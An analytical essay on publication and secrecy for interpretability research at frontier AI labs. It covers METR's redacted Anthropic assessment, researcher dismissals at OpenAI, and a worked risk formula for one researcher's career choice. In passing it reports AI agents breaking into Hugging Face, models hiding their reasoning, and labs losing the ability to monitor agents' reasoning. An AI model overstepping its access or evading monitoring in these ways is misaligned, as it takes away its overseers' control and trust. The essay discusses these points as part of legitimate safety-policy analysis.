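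No frontier lab has publicly described a barrier that keeps its interpretability findings from its training teams. The known arrangements bring interpretability researchers and training teams closer together. Goodfire's researchers are to monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI, and Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that should help within 18 months. This makes sense for safety, because a fault in an unreleased model is easiest to fix while the model is still in training. But when researchers explain a fault to the training team so that it can be fixed, the team may also learn how the model works.

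Labs can guard information when they want to. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR deep access to its research data in autumn 2026 but withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews, according to passages of METR's report that thezvi quotes. A company that can do this could presumably also keep an interpretability result from some of its own staff.

A complete barrier would make the safety team useless to the people whose models it examines. A partial one might let the team pass on verdicts and withhold explanations. If every scan ends in a bare pass or fail, then $n$ scans convey at most

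$$\log_2 2^n = n \text{ bits}.$$

Ten pass-or-fail scans could distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, which is far too little information to explain how features share neurons. It may still be enough to make the scan less useful as a test, as Amodei has warned. But a training team told only that a model failed can do little except try again. The interpretability team could say which training data seems to have caused the fault without explaining the mechanism, and that would often be enough to fix it. Conjecture kept written lists of who knew about each project, which shows that a small company can run this kind of system. A lab with thousands of employees would find it harder, and would have to accept that some of its discoveries would never improve its products.

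### What managers let out

Managers decide what to publish. Publishing a better auditing method brings the company good publicity and attracts recruits. But the saving in computing power is worth more if rivals don't have it, so the company would keep that half of the result private even if nobody there had ever worried about an AI catastrophe.

The leading labs' policies roughly follow this division. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. But it has published much of its interpretability research, including the work on induction heads that later helped the designers of H3. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's researchers have still published methods for interpreting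 neurons and training sparse autoencoders.

Google DeepMind was long the most academic of the three. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish. It delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. Some of the researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. The tighter rules do not seem to have stopped its interpretability team from publishing unflattering news about its own research, since the team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on full reverse-engineering. But outsiders see only the papers that are released, so they can't tell whether others were held back.

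Staff who don't do research can also put pressure on what a lab publishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account from two years ago, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

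If companies hold back findings that would help rivals or embarrass the company, they will make two kinds of mistake. They may withhold a finding that their newest model hides its reasoning, though other developers could use it to check their own models. They may also publish a study of a small circuit because nobody in the company has yet seen how to build anything with it. The first mistake slows safety work and the second speeds up capabilities, so both are bad for differential progress. To avoid both, a company would need a reviewer who does not answer to the product team and who asks Hobbhahn and Chan's question, whether the result advances capabilities faster than alignment.

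### How much a secret slows the frontier

People often discuss publication as a choice between open and closed research, but a secret has very different effects depending on who keeps it. Let $F$ be the effective computing power of the most advanced lab, $x$ that of the lab that makes the discovery, and $g$ the factor by which the discovery improves it. If the lab keeps the result to itself, the frontier moves to

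$$\max(F,\; g x),$$

and if it publishes, and every lab adopts the result, the frontier moves to $gF$. Saving a third of the computing power makes $g$ equal to 1.5. With the leader at 100 (the other starting figures are invented too), the frontier ends up here:

| Who makes the discovery | Frontier if they keep it secret | Frontier if they publish |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab, at 100 | 150 | 150 |
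| A close rival, at 90 | 135 | 150 |
| A lab well behind, at 60 | 100 | 150 |
| A university that trains no large models | 100 | 150 |

So the closer the discoverer is to the frontier, the less secrecy slows it, and if the discoverer is already in front, secrecy doesn't slow it at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the best-known interpretability teams and also train some of the most capable models, so keeping their results private does comparatively little to slow the frontier. But it still deprives outside safety researchers of the new auditing method.

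The leader's secret also keeps the rival at 90, when publication would have lifted it to 135. Amodei hopes that a company with a comfortable lead has room to slow down when its models become dangerous. If it does slow down, the secret will have added some safety after all, but if it uses the lead to release better products, the secret will mostly have increased its market share.

The table leaves out later effects. Published results attract people who improve on them, so over several years publication might push the frontier well past 150. This makes secrecy more valuable than the table suggests. But secrets also leak as employees change jobs, and another lab may make the same discovery, both of which make secrecy less valuable.

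### METR at Anthropic

A lab can also show its secrets to an outside evaluator who agrees not to reveal them. In the most thorough public example, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess the speed of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR staff would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

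The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

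METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which puts a rough limit on how much interpretability can have contributed. At double speed, Anthropic makes one extra year of progress each year, measured at the old pace. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that extra year, everything else, including interpretability, accounts for about ten weeks. If the true speed-up is threefold, the limit is about twenty weeks. But the calculation covers only the *change* in speed. Interpretability could have been helping Anthropic at a steady rate since 2024 without affecting the result. It could also have made the AI systems better at research, which would be counted in AI's share.

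METR's researchers may have seen evidence that would settle this question. They had access to data on Anthropic's past gains in training efficiency and to a record attributing progress to particular employees. If someone on the interpretability team had found a large efficiency gain, it might well appear there. However, METR was investigating whether AI was speeding up research, not where each idea came from, and it could not freely publish what it saw.

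Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended them on commercial grounds, but accepted that they make METR's conclusions harder to check. He thought fuller disclosure would worsen the risks that METR was worried about, and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing (ETV Bharat prints the statement in full). Commercial and safety motives would lead the company to delete much the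 same passages, so an outsider cannot tell from the redactions how much each motive counted.

The argument about acceleration is serious, and critics of interpretability make the same argument for restricted sharing. But people outside the company needed the missing evidence to judge how quickly the danger was growing. METR acknowledged that outsiders would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed to some extent about what the evidence meant. A second group of experts would have been useful in that disagreement.

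### Two versions of a risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had considerably boosted the company's research, but had less than doubled its speed. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording did.

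The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made Anthropic sound further from a warning threshold than it may have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

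Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft against internal documents and messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model's review called the section candid and largely faithful. But the review objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have given a less specific account. Anthropic published this criticism. Relying on a model's opinion of a report about its own safety is odd, as the review acknowledged, but the suggestion was sensible because a company can often describe what a model did without explaining how it built the model.

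Redactions sometimes withhold little that would be useful to the public. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, it found five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. It concluded that disclosing the material would have hurt Anthropic and added little to public understanding of the risk. A report without redactions can still leave out most of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 report summarised internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine.

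The November case differed in its subject. Someone can explain why a model seems unlikely to sabotage its users without revealing how to train it, but it is much harder to explain why a company's research is speeding up without revealing the cause. Interpretability findings could be easy or hard to explain without revealing secrets. An evaluator could probably report that a probe had detected a model planning to deceive someone. But if the evidence made sense only to a reader who knew about a secret new architecture, the company would have the same reason to remove it that Anthropic gave for its redactions in November.

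thezvi would like Congress to subpoena the full METR report. That would at least let someone other than Anthropic decide who needs the evidence, though legislators would need technical help to interpret it and would have to keep it from leaking to other developers.

### Sharing between rivals

Labs could also share safety findings with one another. A company loses little by giving a rival a good deception detector, and it benefits if the rival's models become less likely to cause a disaster. Sharing is harder when a finding also reveals something about the company's designs, and the law may make it harder still.

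After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the public support of the companies' leaders for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

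Altman is right about much of this. The suit is about slowing down, and a lab can publish a probe without making an agreement with anyone. Soares's network across organisations looks more legally exposed, because its members would promise not to use one another's findings to improve capabilities. If the members were rival companies, a court might see that as a promise not to compete. A cautious company lawyer would probably prefer either a public paper or complete silence, the two options Soares hoped to avoid. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which might be enough if it made clear that companies may exchange safety findings.

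### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even where the law allows an exchange, an employee has to carry it out. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

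The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their posts). He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers say he removed sensitive details from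 material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a researcher could break a reasonable rule while trying to do good, and a company could use a vague rule to get rid of an inconvenient critic. Either way, the effect on colleagues may be much the same. Suppose someone on OpenAI's interpretability staff now finds a worrying pattern in a model's activations and wants METR's opinion. A useful description will probably include something about how the model works. If the employee can't tell how much detail would be a breach of trust, the safest course is to say nothing. Wang made this point more strongly, writing that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next "without being told why".

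OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissals at the time in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

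In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. By November OpenAI had signed up four outside assessors, so the dismissals did not end that plan. Employees now have an approved person to talk to, which is better than guessing whom they may talk to. How much this helps will depend on whether OpenAI tells its staff in writing what they may show the assessors, and on what the assessors may tell everyone else.

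David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned shortly before the dismissals became public. He wants AI companies to learn from industries that already manage dangerous technology. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never knowingly met a colleague with experience in making aircraft fly safely. Aviation addresses part of this problem by letting US pilots report their own mistakes and near-misses to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the whole industry. In many cases, the regulator will not penalise pilots for what they report.

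## A worked estimate for one researcher's choice

Suppose a frontier lab offers a researcher a job on its interpretability team. The researcher must decide without knowing what the team will find or how much of it the lab will publish. Nobody can measure the quantities that matter, but writing them down shows which disagreements would change the decision.

The estimate covers one year of the researcher's work:

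- $h$ is the rise in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, for each month by which dangerous AI arrives sooner.
- $k_{\text{in}}$ and $k_{\text{out}}$ are the months of acceleration that the results cause through the host lab and through everyone else who learns of them.
- $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the matching falls in risk, in percentage points, because people use the results to make AI safer.
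- $p$ is the share of the results that reaches others, from 0 for complete secrecy to 1 for full publication.

The net harm is then

$$h\,(k_{\text{in}} + p\,k_{\text{out}}) - (s_{\text{in}} + p\,s_{\text{out}}) = (h k_{\text{in}} - s_{\text{in}}) + p\,(h k_{\text{out}} - s_{\text{out}}) .$$

The part without $p$ is what the work does inside the lab, whether or not anyone else hears of it. The part with $p$ is the effect of sharing, which lowers the risk only if

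$$s_{\text{out}} > h k_{\text{out}} .$$

Neither $k_{\text{in}}$ nor $s_{\text{in}}$ appears in this test, so someone who is sure a project did good inside the lab still has to ask separately whether to publish it.

### Two invented cases

In the table, a careful lab makes good use of a finding that would also help designers elsewhere. A careless lab gets little safety from a finding that would help those designers less. All the numbers are invented, and $h$ is 0.1 in both cases.

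| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| $k_{\text{in}}$ (months) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $k_{\text{out}}$ (months) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| $s_{\text{in}}$ (percentage points) | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| $s_{\text{out}}$ (percentage points) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Change in risk if the work stays secret | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Further change from full publication | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| Total after full publication | 0 | 0 |

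A change of 0.001 percentage points is one chance in 100,000. If the work stays secret, it is worth doing at the careful lab but does harm at the careless one. Publication cancels both the gain and the harm, so the two projects look equally pointless from the published totals alone. The careful lab should therefore keep its result secret, and the careless lab should publish.

Net harm is linear in $p$, so the best choice here is always to share everything or nothing, but in practice this would hold only if all outsiders were alike. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people who work on machine learning do not care about alignment, so a large audience will mostly be more interested in capabilities. Suppose a few trusted outsiders account for 0.003 of the careful lab's $s_{\text{out}}$ but only 0.01 of its $k_{\text{out}}$. Telling only them lowers the risk by a further 0.002, making the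 total gain three times that of complete secrecy. Soares's proposed network depends on such people existing and not leaking.

An employee seldom controls $p$. Nicholas Carlini writes in *career update* that Anthropic publishes its safety research because it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. If the careful lab had this policy and classed the finding as safety research, it would lose its own gain by publishing it.

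### Checking the size of the numbers

One check comes from a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, apparently the LessWrong user habryka, who estimated that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 per cent. The commenter added that someone could reasonably think such norms hardly matter.

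If progress is 10 per cent faster, work that would have taken 60 months takes about 54.5, so dangerous AI arrives five and a half months sooner. If the whole change in risk comes from those months, and the percentages are percentage points, then $h$ is between

$$\frac{0.1}{5.5} \approx 0.02 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{5.5} \approx 0.18 .$$

The invented value of 0.1 is within this range. The invented months of acceleration look much too large for a typical researcher. If the field has 500 people, another invented figure, five years contain 2,500 researcher-years, and five and a half months spread over them come to about an hour and a half per researcher-year. The careful lab's $k_{\text{out}}$ is a day and a half. If everyone in the field had that much effect, they would bring AI forward by 125 months within five years, which is impossible. Dividing every $k$ and $s$ by about 20 would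 be more realistic for a typical researcher. The changes in risk would then be 20 times smaller, with the same signs.

The estimate was part of an argument about whether individuals matter. Its author had said that Gwern, an independent writer, substantially influenced capabilities research without intending to. A sceptic doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. The author replied that almost no individual explains that much, and that the 10 per cent figure was for the effect of norms that many people follow. The sceptic agreed that norms could matter a lot, but said they would also affect interpretability. The sceptic thought the proposed norms would make extinction more likely on balance, and still held that almost no individual has a substantial effect.

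The two largely agree about individuals, but a tiny share of a very large effect can still be important. After the division by 20, the careless lab's secret work adds one chance in two million of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that would be 4,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one person's year of work.

An anonymous adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes an argument like the sceptic's. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only a six-thousandth of a year's progress, which is again about an hour and a half. The adviser used this to defend taking a capabilities job for the experience, since what a person learns there might do far more for safety later. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, finds some merit in the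 argument but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

### Rare large insights

Both averages assume everyone contributes about equally. Another of 80,000 Hours' anonymous experts, quoted in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, says top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". Hobbhahn and Chan expect findings to be just as uneven, for both safety and capabilities.

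The careful lab's averages could come from a very uneven mixture. Say that 99 years in 100 produce an ordinary result, with $k_{\text{out}}$ at 0.02 and $s_{\text{out}}$ at 0.003. The remaining year produces a major insight that would speed up everyone else by three months and lower the risk by 0.1 points through its uses in safety. The averages are still about 0.05 and 0.004, so on average publication does harm. But publishing an ordinary result lowers the risk by 0.001, while publishing the major insight raises it by

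$$0.1 \times 3 - 0.1 = 0.2 .$$

A researcher who published the ordinary results but held back the major insight would lower the risk by about 0.002 a year, counting the gain inside the lab. That is twice the reduction from keeping everything secret.

This is a good reason to judge each result separately, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommend. That approach works only if the researcher recognises the major insight before publishing it, which can be hard, as induction heads show. A record without harm is little reassurance, because on these numbers a researcher has a 95 per cent chance of going five years without a major insight.

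### Whether someone else would take the job

The estimate so far assumes that no one would do the work if the researcher turned the job down. But the lab may hire another person, who would also produce results. *Replaceability* is the extent to which that person would have the same effect as the researcher.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains replaceability with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so the first surgeon's work saved fewer than 100 extra lives. Co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote the article partly to apologise for oversimplifying the idea. Some people had concluded that their work at a good charity hardly mattered, and 80,000 Hours had used the idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs.

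Todd gives three reasons why replaceability rarely cancels a person's effect. The employer may not be able to fill the post at the same salary. The employer's first choice is probably better at the job than the runner-up. And a runner-up who isn't hired does something else instead.

Let $N$ be the net harm of the researcher's work at the lab and $A$ that of the researcher's work elsewhere. Let $N'$ and $A'$ be the same for the runner-up, and $q$ the chance that the lab would hire the runner-up instead. Taking the job changes the risk by

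$$(N - A) - q\,(N' - A') .$$

For secret work at the careless lab, $N$ is 0.001. If $q$ is 0.8, the runner-up would have half the researcher's effect in every respect, and neither would affect the risk elsewhere, then taking the job adds $0.001 - 0.8 \times 0.0005 = 0.0006$ to the risk, so most of the harm remains. But if the runner-up would speed up the lab just as much as the researcher and do nothing for safety, $N'$ is 0.002 and taking the job lowers the risk by 0.0006.

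People who say that somebody worse would do it anyway are hoping for that second result. Their argument depends on knowing a good deal about the runner-up. 80,000 Hours thinks the effect is usually too hard to model to count for much. It reads high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as signs that they are short of talent, in which case an extra person would add to the total work done. It also objects on moral grounds that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

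Replaceability can also make a beneficial job the worse choice. At the careful lab, secret work lowers the risk by 0.001. If the lab has the same chance of hiring a runner-up who is half as effective, the researcher's own contribution is 0.0006. If the researcher could lower the risk by 0.0008 by working for an independent evaluator, that would be the better choice.

Neel Nanda thinks companies leave a lot of useful safety work undone. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he used to assume somebody would already be doing anything that made the company money, but now thinks this is badly wrong. Staff are busy, and many machine learning researchers prefer fixing current problems to predicting future ones. Without a safety team to push them through, some safety measures that nobody at a company would oppose would take a very long time or never happen. When a problem becomes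 urgent, the usual fix is to train on more examples of good behaviour, which Nanda doubts would work for deception.

If Nanda is right, $s_{\text{in}}$ is harder to replace than it looks. He also expects $k_{\text{in}}$ to be above zero for nearly all good safety work, because a model that does what people want is a better product. He therefore judges a project by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities.

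### Working outside on open models

A researcher who turns the lab down could study open-weight models at a university or a non-profit. If they publish everything, the lab can read it too, so $k_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{in}}$ do not disappear. If the results are equally good, publishing from outside has the same effect as publishing from inside, except that the lab gets no head start.

Research done outside a lab may not be as good. According to 80,000 Hours, the advantages of working inside include stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Working outside probably reduces the research's contribution to safety more than its contribution to capabilities, because someone inside still has to adapt an outsider's probe to an unreleased model. If this reduction cut the careful lab's $s_{\text{in}}$ from 0.003 to 0.001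 and nothing else changed, publishing from outside would raise the risk by 0.002.

Outsiders, unlike employees, can keep a result from the lab. In the careless lab's case, the harm comes through the lab and the benefit through everyone else, so an outsider who made the same finding and could share it with everyone except that lab would lower the risk by 0.001. Publishing openly would also give the result to the lab, so in practice the outsider would have to share it with a restricted group of evaluators and researchers, who would probably provide only part of the benefit.

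So a researcher does best to choose the job and the publication policy together. A lab job looks most attractive to someone who expects to check unreleased models and trusts the lab to act on what they find. Outside work suits someone whose results would be useful mainly to other researchers, or who wants to decide who sees them.

### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours substantially updated its advice on working at frontier AI companies in August 2024, and its verdict is "it's complicated". It includes interpretability among the roles that may be some of the best for reducing AI risk, and thinks these roles can do good even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous. It recommends avoiding most other jobs there, from model scaling to marketing, unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed. As a rule of thumb, it advises against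 work whose primary effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

Some of its reasons concern $h$. If computing power keeps growing while AI research slows down, progress could be faster and more dangerous later, so a month's delay now may be worth less than it seems. A month gained by an unusually responsible lab might even reduce the risk. The formula would then need a separate, lower $h$ for the host lab. If that value were 0.05, secret work at the careful lab would lower the risk by 0.002 instead of 0.001.

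Other reasons concern the job's effect on the researcher. Colleagues may gradually change a newcomer's views, and pay that rewards staying can make it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit. It also warns them to watch for changes in their role, because it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other work. An interpretability researcher who moved to the training team could raise $k_{\text{in}}$ far more than any paper would.

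In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains one such decision in unusual detail, although his job was to help design Claude's character, not to study its activations. He writes that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. The person's own work can outweigh this. In the formula, a respected researcher who helps the lab recruit or win public trust adds to $k_{\text{in}}$ even in a year without results.

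Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and accepts that he is adding to an already high concentration of safety researchers at one company. One commenter said the essay read like a full justification for *not* taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The reply seems fairer, since he had set out the objections at length himself.

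Short timelines weaken the case for taking a lab job to build skills. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), Todd calculates that someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive needs four or five years to make up for the lost work, so doing this makes little sense for someone who expects the decisive period to end in two years. Todd thinks most people should still plan for at least five to ten years, because there will be useful things to do after very powerful AI arrives.

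The advice for people who already work at a frontier company has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". In one of its examples, a group of OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led OpenAI to make clarifications and commitments. An interpretability researcher could also have that kind of influence, which would belong in $s_{\text{in}}$ even if the year's research found nothing.
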